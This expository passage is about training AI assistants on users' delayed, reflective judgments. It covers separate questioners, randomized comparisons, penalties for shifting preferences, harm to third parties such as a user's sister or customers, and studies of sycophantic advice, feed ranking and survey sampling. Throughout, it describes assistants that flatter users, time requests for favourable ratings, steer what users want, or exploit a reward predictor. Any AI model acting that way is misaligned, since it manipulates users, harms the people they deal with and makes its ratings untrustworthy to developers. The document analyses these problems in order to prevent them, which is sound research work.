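The easiest remedy is a separate questioner. If the assistant asks "Are you glad you took my advice?", a user may say yes out of politeness, and the assistant may learn to ask at moments when people feel grateful. Using a plain form or a different model removes both problems. The questioner must not be rewarded for favorable answers, and if it comes from the same developer, it may share the assistant's slant. A developer could check whether the questioner affects the answers by randomly varying who asks. However, a separate questioner can't remove the influence the assistant has already had. If a month of conversations has turned a user against their sister, the user will give the same answer whoever asks.

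The developer can get an answer that the assistant has not influenced by asking before the conversations begin. On the first day, the user might say, "I want us to be close again." The developer can then judge the month by that statement, which ranks the two assistants correctly in the example. But an early answer can't reflect anything the user learns later. If the user learns that the sister has been taking money from their mother, the user may have good reason to want distance. Early answers may also be unstable, particularly on subjects the user has never considered, so a developer should collect them twice before treating a later change as meaningful.

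Randomized comparison groups, which protect delayed rewards against confounding, are also the best way to measure the assistant's influence. The developer gives some users a different version of the assistant, or delays their access to it, and later asks everyone the same questions. If 40% of the people who used the assistant want less contact with their family after a month, compared with 30% of those who didn't, the assistant probably caused the 10-point difference. Kirk and colleagues' trial found this kind of effect, a stronger wish for AI companionship among users of warm chatbots. If a developer had then asked those users whether they wanted a warm companion, some of the demand would have come from using the chatbot.

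This method needs about 350 people per group to reliably detect a 10-point difference and more than 8,000 to detect a 2-point difference. It measures how much preferences shifted overall but doesn't identify which users the assistant influenced, so researchers can't use it to correct one person's rating. It also doesn't show whether the shift was good.

Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each point by which an assistant shifts users' preferences. Suppose the assistant that turns users against their sisters shifts preferences by 20 points, as in the weekly figures, and the one that helps users make peace doesn't shift them. With a penalty of 0.2 per point, their scores become 9 − 4 = 5 and 6, so the better assistant scores higher. With a penalty of 0.1, the scores become 7 and 6, and the worse assistant scores higher. The data don't show which penalty is right. A large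 penalty would also punish an assistant for telling users true things that change their minds, and the safest way to avoid it would be to say nothing of substance. Training would favor influence on whatever the questionnaire doesn't cover. Because influence is measured across whole groups, the measurement is better suited to choosing between versions of a model than to scoring single replies.

Combining early and late judgments may be more practical. The developer could score each outcome under both the user's original preferences and their final ones, then use the lower score. In the example, helping users make peace scores 6 and turning them against their sisters scores 0. An assistant could no longer gain by changing what users want, but it would also get no credit when a user changes their mind for good reasons. For those cases, the questioner could show users their original answer and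 ask what changed. Someone can check an answer like "I found out she was taking money from our mother." If a user says "I finally see what she's really like," the developer would have to read the conversations to find out whether the user worked this out alone or the assistant repeated it every evening.

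## Testing whether reflective judgments are fairer to third parties

A user's judgment can be stable, well informed and free of the assistant's influence but still be unfair to someone else, such as the user's sister. In the television study, hindsight changed shoppers' ratings because they learned that a purchase had been bad for them. When an interaction harms someone else, the user may never learn anything that would lower their rating of it.

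### What reflection can change

Suppose a user values an action at

$$V = u + \alpha w$$

where $u$ is the effect on the user, $w$ is the effect on other people, and $\alpha$ is the weight the user gives those people. If $\alpha$ is 1, the user counts other people's losses like their own. If it is 0, the user is indifferent to them, and if it is negative, the user wants to hurt them. Any cost that comes back to the user, such as a sister who stops answering, belongs in $u$. The formula assumes that one scale can measure benefits to different people, which economists have long disputed, but it helps to separate effects that are easy to confuse.

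Reflection can correct $u$, correct the user's beliefs about $w$, or raise $\alpha$. Only the last two directly concern other people. Two cases, both with $\alpha = 0.2$, show the difference. In the first, the angry user chooses between a cutting message and a mild one. In the second, a user who runs a small business chooses between a misleading sales letter and an honest one.

| Action | $u$ | $w$ | $u + 0.2w$ |
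|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting message, at first | 3 | −4 | 2.2 |
| Cutting message, in hindsight | 1 | −4 | 0.2 |
| Mild message | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Misleading letter, at first and in hindsight | 3 | −4 | 2.2 |
| Honest letter | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

Hindsight reverses the choice between the two messages. The user learns that the cutting message benefited them less than they expected, and its value falls from 2.2 to 0.2. This helps the sister, but a completely selfish user would also have changed their mind, because the cutting message benefits them by only 1 and the milder one by 2. A developer who finds that hindsight ratings favor milder messages therefore can't conclude from this alone that users have become more considerate.

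The business owner has no such reason to reconsider. The misleading letter brought in the expected money, so the owner still rates it above the honest one a month later. The owner would rate the honest letter higher only if $3 - 4\alpha < 2$, so $\alpha$ must exceed 0.25. Below that threshold, the owner's rating leaves out most of the customers' loss. The externality here is $(1-\alpha)w$, or −3.2 out of −4.

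Better information about $w$ might help. If the owner learns that customers lost 6 instead of 4, the misleading letter's value falls to 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, below the honest letter's. Calming down can also raise $\alpha$. If the angry user gives the sister a weight of −0.2 on Thursday and 0.2 on Friday, the cutting message's value drops from 3.8 to 2.2 before anyone knows how she reacted.

Hindsight can also make things worse for third parties, because users sometimes find that they faced no consequences for harming others. Suppose business owners fear that half of all misleading letters will bring complaints that wipe out the gain. They expect a $u$ of 1.5, so they value the misleading letter at 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and prefer the honest one. Some send the misleading letter anyway, and only one in twenty of those letters brings complaints. In hindsight the average $u$ is 2.85, so they value the misleading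 letter at 2.05, slightly more than the honest one. Training on those ratings would remove the protection that customers had from the owners' fear of complaints.

Hindsight therefore most protects people who can make the user regret hurting them. A sister can stop answering the user's calls, but a customer who never discovers the deception has no such way to make the user regret it.

A direct test would measure $\alpha$ before and after reflection. The developer would offer users pairs of drafts in which the one that benefits the user more also does more harm to someone else, and look for the point at which users switch to the less harmful draft. A user who gives up 1 point to spare another person 4 has an $\alpha$ of at least 0.25. Someone other than the user would have to estimate the harm. Each of the studies below covers only part of this test.

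### Advice that makes people less willing to apologize

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI advice. The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either affirmed what the poster had done or disagreed with it.

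In the third experiment of their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight turns. They told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they felt they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and averaged the answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

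The table shows the estimated effect of affirming advice compared with disapproving advice, in points on a seven-point scale. The two experiments with imagined disputes differed in what else the researchers varied.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
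| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to make amends. Training on those ratings would push the assistant toward advice that makes people less likely to apologize to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

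Participants gave these ratings right after reading the reply or finishing the chat, so the experiments don't show what they would have said a month later. Time alone may not help, because people who leave a conversation surer that they were right have less reason to reconsider, and if they never apologize, they may never hear the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. In terms of the formula, users may estimate the harm as lower or care less about it.

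The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral group. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Without a neutral group, some of the difference may come from the disapproving model, which condemned people's actions whatever they had done. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have felt pushed to apologize for something they had a right to do. The study measured intentions and didn't follow up with the other people in these conflicts. Akbulut and colleagues describe the effects of personalized models on users' relationships as largely unexamined.

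Warning labels are unlikely to solve the problem. When the researchers told people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human, people trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much.

### Asking people what they want to see

Social media researchers have tested something closer to a change of training signal. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose by predicting engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user wanted most.

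The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet readers valued the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. This looks like the ideal case for replacing revealed preferences with stated ones.

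The stated-preference timeline contained less anger and hostility overall than the algorithm's selection, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, and the two timelines did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' feelings about either side.

The formula explains this pattern well. A tweet that insults the reader's party is unpleasant for the reader and so lowers $u$, while one that insults the other party mostly affects other people and so lowers $w$. Selecting tweets by readers' stated preferences removed much of what hurt the readers but left in most of what hurt others.

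When a reader wanted two tweets equally, Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the one without hostility toward the other side first, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostility toward opponents in what readers saw, without showing them more content from their own side. By readers' own ratings, the selected tweets were just as good, because the change only broke ties. There must have been many ties, since the scale had just three answers (yes, indifferent and no).

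These comparisons were exploratory, and the pool was very small. Half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Readers also answered right after seeing each tweet, so their stated preferences were only slightly more reflective than clicks. Even so, the study suggests that a developer can replace a bad signal with a better one and still leave third parties no better off.

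### Rushed choices and prejudice

Quick reactions can disadvantage people in ways that users would reject if they noticed. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by having people choose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

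In the first experiment, with 981 people, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For unhurried participants the difference was 1.4 points, which was only marginally significant. The pattern did not recur in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the differences were 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 points for unhurried ones, neither distinguishable from zero.

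The researchers then trained an algorithm to rank films using each set of choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher. In the second experiment, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 positions, even though the choices had shown no clear bias. Averaging over many choices removes much of the random variation and reveals a small, consistent tendency. Ranking can then exaggerate that tendency, because a tiny difference in predicted clicks is enough to move one film above another. A reward model could pick up prejudice in the same way from ratings that look fair when a developer checks them directly.

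Agan and colleagues also examined Facebook in the United States. Its News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than posts by other friends, even after the researchers accounted for how much the user wanted to see each post. They detected no bias in the feature that suggests new friends. Users said they made decisions about friends more carefully than they reacted to posts, which fits the theory, though the two systems differ in many other ways. The results followed the same pattern in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims.

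These findings seem to conflict with those from Twitter, where asking people what they wanted did little to help the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that the kind of group matters. Many people would be embarrassed to find that they favor films recommended by people of their own race, but they may be comfortable disliking the other political party. More thought can remove a bias the user disowns, but it will probably preserve one they endorse. A user who feels contempt for a sister could disown that feeling or endorse it.

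### Does thinking longer make people more generous?

Developers could expect reflective judgments to be kinder if deliberation generally raised $\alpha$, but a famous set of experiments suggested the opposite. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a shared pool than people who had to wait. One explanation is that people cooperate out of habit because cooperation usually benefits them in everyday life. When they stop to think about a one-time game with strangers, they notice that they would end up with more by keeping the money.

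A large replication did not reproduce the effect. *Registered Replication Report* (2017), by Bouwmeester and colleagues, combined 21 preregistered repeats of the key experiment. With all participants included, the contributions of the hurried and delayed groups differed by less than half a percentage point, compared with 8.6 points in the original data. But almost two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When everyone who broke the time limits was excluded, a difference of about 10 points returned, probably because people who manage to answer quickly differ from those who don't.

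A developer could easily make the same mistake with reflective ratings. Suppose it asks a random group of users to complete a reflection exercise and a third of them do. If those who finish are kinder than users who weren't asked, this may be because kinder or more patient people are more likely to finish. The developer should compare everyone it asked with everyone it didn't.

The wider literature gives little reason to expect a large effect in either direction. Across 82 experiments on cooperation, with 29,315 participants, encouraging intuition had a small positive effect on average, but the effect came entirely from six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion. In 22 experiments on giving money away with no prospect of return, encouraging intuition seemed to make women more generous and had no significant effect on men. These games involved small sums and anonymous strangers,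 so the results may not apply to family quarrels. Still, a developer can't assume that people give more generous answers when they take longer to respond.

Deliberative polling has more encouraging results. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. When Texas electricity companies held these polls in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. In a 2019 poll of American voters, Republican support for reducing refugee admissions fell sharply, and supporters of each party came to feel more warmly toward the other.

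These changes benefited people beyond the participants, but the participants did much more than reflect. They received new facts, heard from people with different lives and had moderators who kept the discussion civil. They may also have wanted to look reasonable in front of strangers. A user who fills in a form alone at home gets only the time to reflect. If deliberation is fairer because other people are present, a private hindsight rating lacks the main source of that fairness.

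### Remembering one's own selfishness

A user who behaved badly also has to remember it accurately, and some people have a motive not to. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020), 3,190 people across five experiments decided how to split money with a series of anonymous partners. In four of the experiments, they also said how much it would be fair for someone in their position to keep. Later, in a surprise memory test, the researchers asked participants how much they had given on average and paid them for accurate answers.

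People who had given less than they considered fair remembered being more generous than they were, while those who had met their own standard remembered accurately, even if that standard was low. The bias appeared even when participants were paid less for every percentage point of error. The effects were modest, and a minority of people fell short of their own standard (231 of 709 in one experiment).

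To test whether guilt was involved, Carlson and colleagues required another group to make the same transfers as earlier participants. Among those who felt no responsibility for the transfers, even people whose gifts fell below their own standard showed no bias. This makes it less likely that people had forgotten and were filling in what they normally do. The researchers can't fully rule out that some participants remembered correctly and were willing to lose money to look generous.

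This means that hindsight ratings rely on memory that is least reliable when third parties most need it to be accurate. A business owner who believes in honest dealing but sends a misleading letter may later remember it as only a bit optimistic. An owner who sees nothing wrong with misleading customers will remember the letter accurately and still be satisfied with it. The developer can correct the first owner's memory by showing them the letter, but this won't change the second owner's values. Rereading the letter also won't show either owner what happened to the customers.

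The experiment with forced transfers suggests that users who feel the assistant made the decision may remember a cruel message more accurately, because it threatens their self-image less. For the same reason, they may feel less need to put things right. Nobody seems to have tested either effect with assistants.

### Personal and ethical preferences

The signals described so far mostly measure what users want for themselves. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished these personal preferences from ethical preferences. Personal preferences guide what a person does, and they include whatever concern for others the person happens to have. Ethical preferences are the ones a person holds when judging impersonally, as if they had an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects.

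With one seller and one customer, someone equally likely to be either would expect (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 from the misleading letter and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 from the honest one, which is the same ranking as with $\alpha = 1$. A business owner can sincerely prefer to send the misleading letter and also prefer a world in which nobody does. Thinking longer about "Which letter do you want?" won't necessarily lead the owner from the first preference to the second, because the second answers a different question.

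This affects how to word an interview. Users answer "Should assistants help people send cruel messages?" for everyone, so it is a good question for protecting the sister but a poor one for a personal setting.

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen argued that two sets of preferences were too few to describe a person, and he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Concern about the torture of others is sympathy if knowing about it makes someone feel sick, and commitment if it doesn't make them feel worse off but they think it is wrong and are ready to act against it. Sympathy can show up in a rating because it affects how satisfied people are, but commitment may lead them to choose something that leaves them less satisfied.

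A satisfaction rating can penalize an assistant for helping a user do the right thing. Suppose a user would have enjoyed sending their sister a cutting message but sends a mild one because they think insulting her is wrong. They might rate the outcome 3 out of 5 yet be sure they chose correctly. A follow-up form could distinguish the two judgments by including both "Was it the right thing to do?" and "How satisfied are you?"

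Sen also suggested that people can rank their own rankings. The business owner might wish to be someone who acts on the ethical ranking. This second-order preference would help customers, but only because of the kind of person the owner wants to be, and someone else might wish to be more ruthless. Harsanyi argued that malice and other antisocial preferences should not count in moral decisions, which in the formula would mean treating a negative $\alpha$ as zero.

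### Remedies for harm to others

A developer can ask users about effects on other people, ask the people affected, or set limits that apply regardless of what the user wants. The following table compares the user's own judgment with two ways of protecting others. The complaint comes from the tenant with the broken boiler, and the figures are invented.

| Action | $u$ | $w$ | User's own value ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Others count fully ($\alpha = 1$) | Under a limit on deception |
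|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sales letter | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | Allowed |
| Misleading sales letter | 3 | −4 | 2.2 | −1 | Blocked |
| Very profitable misleading letter | 10 | −4 | 9.2 | 6 | Blocked |
| Harsh but truthful complaint to the landlord | 5 | −4 | 4.2 | 1 | Allowed |
| Polite complaint that the landlord ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |

The easiest change is to add questions to the follow-up form. Asking "Who else did this affect, and what happened to them?" can correct the user's beliefs about $w$ and remind the user of people the conversation may have left out. Asking "If you had received this letter, would you have wanted the assistant to write it?" elicits an ethical preference that a satisfaction rating would miss.

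Giving such answers even a small weight can change the outcome. The business owner values the misleading letter at 2.2 personally and −1 ethically. If ethical answers make up 10% of the reward, the letter scores 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 = 1.88, less than the honest letter's 2. With the same weight, the very profitable letter would score 0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.88, so the ethical answers wouldn't prevent it. The questions also still rely on the user, and someone who got away with something may not know how it harmed others, may remember it too favorably, or may realize that an honest answer would make the assistant less obliging next time.

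Asking the people affected gives the developer an estimate of $w$ that doesn't depend on the user's knowledge or conscience. The user's reflection can't replace this. The sister knows whether she gave way because she was persuaded or because she dreaded the next message. If the developer's estimate of the harm is accurate, the developer can add 0.8$w$ to the user's own value, which makes up exactly for what a user with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 leaves out. Even an imprecise estimate can help. With the ordinary misleading letter, adding anything more than 0.05$w$ makes the honest one win.

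Contacting real recipients is difficult, however. The developer would need the user's permission, and asking the sister might reveal a private conversation or even restart the quarrel. Users with something to hide would refuse, so the sample would miss many of the worst cases. It would be more practical to recruit people who have been in the recipient's position and ask them to judge drafts written for invented cases. They could say how a message would affect them without learning anything about a real user.

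Recipients' approval also has weaknesses. The landlord would probably give a justified complaint the lowest rating, so the developer should also count the tenant's benefit, as the table does. Recipients, like users, need hindsight, so a panel that judges sales letters has to know the facts.

Fixed limits protect people in cases where weighting their interests does not. Even when customers' interests get full weight, the very profitable letter scores 6 and beats the honest one, because the seller's gain outweighs the customers' loss. A rule against deceiving third parties blocks that letter however much the seller gains. *Position* recommends adding constraints for harm to others, and notes that developers currently audit wider effects only afterwards, if at all. A constraint doesn't depend on the user's honesty, and the user can't remove it by deciding on reflection that they are fine with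 the harm.

The limit should usually refer to a kind of conduct, such as deception or threats, instead of an amount of displeasure. The complaint and the misleading letters all have a $w$ of −4, so a rule that blocked everything below −3 would also stop the tenant from making a truthful complaint. But a rule about conduct can miss a legal, truthful message that is needlessly cruel, or a practice that harms each of a thousand people so slightly that it may never look like harm to any one of them.

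Someone also has to decide the rules, and users with complaints about landlords will want different rules than landlords will. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that everyone with a stake negotiate the norms would apply here. Deliberative polls are one way to organize such negotiations, and they would have to include people in the sister's position as well as users. Answers to Harsanyi's question could help, because they show which rules people support before they know which side of a quarrel they will be on.

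Whatever rules the developer adopts, it can test a new model against them before release. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A developer could run a similar test to compare a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on reflective ratings. Because the forum has its own norms, it makes sense to have other groups judge the same posts too. If the model trained on reflective ratings sided with wrongdoers just as often, it might be giving users better advice without helping the people they had wronged.

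The remedies work best in combination. Limits can rule out deception and threats, and recipients' judgments can help choose among the remaining drafts. If those judgments don't favor either of two drafts, the user's preference can decide. Conversely, if the user likes two drafts equally, the assistant can, at no loss to the user, pick the one that is kinder to the sister, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets.

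## Collecting reflective judgments at scale

A user can give a thumbs-up in a second. To get a reflective judgment, the developer has to reach the same user days or weeks later, show them the conversation and persuade them to answer several questions. Most people ignore requests like this, so the developer needs to choose carefully whom to ask and which conversations to ask about.

### A collection plan

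| Decision | A reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Users who agreed to a follow-up, plus a recruited panel | The panel shows how people who ignore requests might have answered |
| Which conversations | Mostly advice about relationships and health, plus a random sample of everything else | The random sample can reveal problems that nobody expected |
| When | About a week after a message, or months after a decision such as leaving a job | The results have to arrive first |
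| How often | At most once every three months per user | People who get too many requests stop answering |
| What consent | Separate questions about contacting the user, keeping the conversation and training on the answer | A user may accept one and refuse another |

The end of the conversation is a good time to ask for consent, with a question like "May we ask you next week how this went?" Users don't know the result yet, so regret can't influence who agrees, though it can still influence who answers the follow-up.

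The developer sets some answers aside for testing, for example those from every fifth user. About 2,600 answers for each of two model versions are enough to detect a fall in regret from 20% to 17%. With many more answers, the developer can fit a reward model that predicts the later judgment from the conversation, then train the assistant on the reward model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

### Two relevant answers from a million conversations

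In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, the developer asks about 2% of them, and 10% of the users asked reply, which gives 2,000 judgments. If a problem occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a little more often than the severe cases in the study of Claude, about two of those judgments will concern it, and there is about a one in seven chance that the developer will get none. Two judgments are also too few to measure how common the problem is, because they are compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in 280.

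The developer can do better by choosing which conversations to ask about. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, and these include 700 of the 1,000 with the problem. The developer asks about all of the flagged conversations and sends its other 10,000 requests to a random sample of the rest. If it pays users $2 per answer, the two approaches compare like this:

| | Random requests | Targeted requests |
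|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers about the problem | 2 | 70 |
| Cost of each answer about the problem | $2,000 | $57 |

The targeted answers make the problem look far too common, since it appears in 3.5% of them instead of 0.1%. To correct for this, the developer gives more weight to answers from conversations that were less likely to enter the sample:

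$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{p_i r_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ reports the problem and 0 if it doesn't, $p_i$ is the chance that the developer asked about that conversation, and $r_i$ is the chance that the user answered. The developer asked about every flagged conversation and 10% of users replied, so each of those answers has a weight of 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10. It asked about one in 99 of the other conversations, so each answer about those has a weight of 990. The 70 answers from flagged conversations represent 700 conversations with the problem.

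The other 300 are much harder to measure because the developer gets an average of only 0.3 answers about them. About three times in four, it gets none and estimates a total of 700, but a single answer raises the estimate to 1,690. Targeting therefore provides many examples of the problems a classifier can recognize, but few of the problems it misses.

Weights matter less when the developer trains a reward model. If the developer chose conversations by their content, which is also part of the reward model's input, the extra answers mostly improve predictions for that kind of conversation. If the developer chose them by something outside that input, such as whether the user later cancelled a subscription, it needs the weights because the reward model will otherwise predict too much regret.

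### Users who don't answer

The formula assumes that the developer knows how likely each user was to answer. But someone who regrets a conversation may have stopped using the assistant, or may not want to reread it. Suppose 20% of users regret a certain kind of conversation, and 6% of them answer, compared with 11% of other users. The overall response rate is 10%, but only 12% of the answers express regret. Sending ten times as many requests would make the estimate look more precise, but it would still be about 12% instead of 20%.

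Weighting the answers by things the developer can observe, such as how often people have used the assistant since, removes some of this error. Following up with a small random sample of the people who didn't answer works better. In this example, the developer could pick 500 of the 18,000 users who ignored the request at random, offer them a larger payment and send reminders. If 300 reply and are typical of the 18,000, about 21% will express regret. Combining the two groups gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 21%, or about 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

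The 200 who still don't reply may have the most regrets. The developer can't contact people who have closed their accounts unless they agreed to it beforehand. A recruited panel loses fewer people. In the British trial of personal advice, about 95% of participants returned after two or three weeks. But people who know researchers will ask about their conversations may not bring the assistant their worst quarrels.

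### What social media platforms learned from surveys

Social media companies have combined clicks with survey answers for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with 18 participants, including representatives of seven major platforms. Much of the paper's evidence is what the participants reported about their own companies.

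Five of the seven platforms used item-level surveys, which ask about one post or video, with questions like "Is this post worth your time?" Because few users see each survey, the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer, then use the predictions in ranking. One platform said its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2. Even weak predictions can have an effect when they influence many rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

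Cunningham and colleagues give no response rates for these surveys, but they report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use the controls that change what they see. They also found that wording mattered a great deal. People rarely chose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one unfavorable option. A developer could use the same kind of scale to distinguish adequate from excellent advice. But companies can also search for wording that supports a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its question about whether a post was "good for the world" partly in this way.

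User-level surveys, which ask about the whole experience or about life in general, were much less sensitive. Large changes in ranking typically moved measures of well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about one major change and found no difference in well-being. An assistant's developer will therefore probably learn more from a specific question, such as "Are you and your sister speaking?", than from "How satisfied are you with your life?"

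Several platforms said that at least one of their survey-prediction models was correlated with long-term retention, though others were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. The platforms' experience also comes from recommendation, where a user sees hundreds of items and the company only has to rank them. Most of their surveys asked for an immediate reaction.

### Can a model answer for the user?

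Developers would hardly need to ask users for their later judgments if a language model could predict them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much a model misses without the user's help. They collected 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about a response or corrected it. A large model and a small model each revised the responses twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. According to an automated check, the large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while the small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it.

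The researchers then had a stronger model, which did not see the feedback, compare the two revisions. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time if the large model had written both revisions, and 54% of the time if the small one had. Otherwise it chose the faulty revision or called a tie.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automated check agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The check also covered whether a revision addressed the feedback, which favors revisions written with that feedback. A second test, in which the researchers put errors into good answers, is more convincing. For instance, they changed a command that deletes inactive accounts so that it deletes every account. In this test, agreement with annotators was 0.81, and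 feedback raised the large model's success from 86% to 96%. But when only the revision with feedback was correct, the judge chose it just 55% of the time.

When the large model acted as the judge, it picked the correct revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. A developer who uses a similar model to predict users' regrets will therefore probably get the worst predictions about errors the assistant can't fix on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded feedback that applied to only one user, such as a request for a vegan recipe. A model would be even less likely to guess something like "she apologized last week, and I forgot to mention it."

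User behavior can supply some of the missing information. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) predicted how satisfied people were with the AI summaries above their search results. Their model's input is the query, the summary and a record of what the user did, including how long they looked at the summary, which links they opened and what they searched for next. The model has to interpret each action before predicting a score. For example, half a minute on a linked page could mean that the summary left something out, or that it made the user curious.

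The researchers trained the model on ratings that users of a commercial search engine gave in a pop-up questionnaire, then tested it on 1,318 other queries. Its predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.46, compared with at most 0.37 for language models that saw only the query and the summary. Its predictions were still off by an average of 1.08 points on a five-point scale. Four automated measures of whether a summary was faithful to its sources correlated with satisfaction at below 0.1, so a model that predicts satisfaction well may still be a poor guide to accuracy.

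These users rated the summary while it was on the screen, so Wang and colleagues predicted immediate approval. The same approach might also predict later judgments. For example, a user who comes back to ask how to apologize to a sister probably regrets the message they sent. But the developer would need real later judgments to train such a model, and more of them to test it.

### Checking predictions against real follow-ups

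A fair test uses people whose answers weren't used in training, as Wang and colleagues did by keeping each user's queries together. It also has to focus on people who changed their minds. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users repeat their first rating a week later. A model that copies the first rating will be right 80% of the time, but it will miss all 200 changes, which are the reason for asking again. The developer should report accuracy separately for those 200 users and for each subject, since a platform's model might do well on posts about cats and badly on politics.

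A model that passes this test can stretch the real answers further without replacing them. The developer averages the predictions for all $N$ conversations, then corrects them by the average error among the $n$ conversations with real answers:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is a predicted judgment and $y$ a real one. Suppose the model predicts regret in 15% of all conversations. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations with real answers, it predicts regret in 14%, but users express regret in 19%. The corrected estimate is 15 + (19 − 14) = 20%.

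Predictions help more when they correlate more strongly with the real answers. With a correlation of 0.46, adding predictions makes 2,000 real answers at most as informative about the average as roughly 2,540 real answers alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 2,080. So predictions with correlations in this range save a developer relatively few questions. The developer also has to keep collecting real answers after training starts, because the assistant may learn to exploit the predictor, as it can with any proxy.

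### Stored conversations and lost revenue

To ask a user about a conversation a week after it happened, the developer has to store it along with a way to contact the user. Conversations about family quarrels contain some of the most sensitive material people type. Much of it concerns someone else, such as a sister, who hasn't agreed to let the developer keep it even if the user has.

A developer could keep the transcript on the user's device, show it to them there, and collect only their rating, the conversation's topic and the model version. That is enough to compare two versions but not to train a reward model, which needs the conversation as input. The developer could therefore use this private method for most follow-ups and ask a smaller group to share full transcripts, with names removed and a fixed deletion date. Removing names doesn't always hide the identity of someone the user discusses,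 such as a sister, especially from people who know the family.

Money is another obstacle, especially under the usage-based pricing that *Position* criticizes, because the company earns more when people use the assistant more. A flat subscription weakens the incentive to increase use, since a subscriber who writes fewer messages costs less to serve. But the company still loses revenue if the user no longer needs the assistant and cancels.

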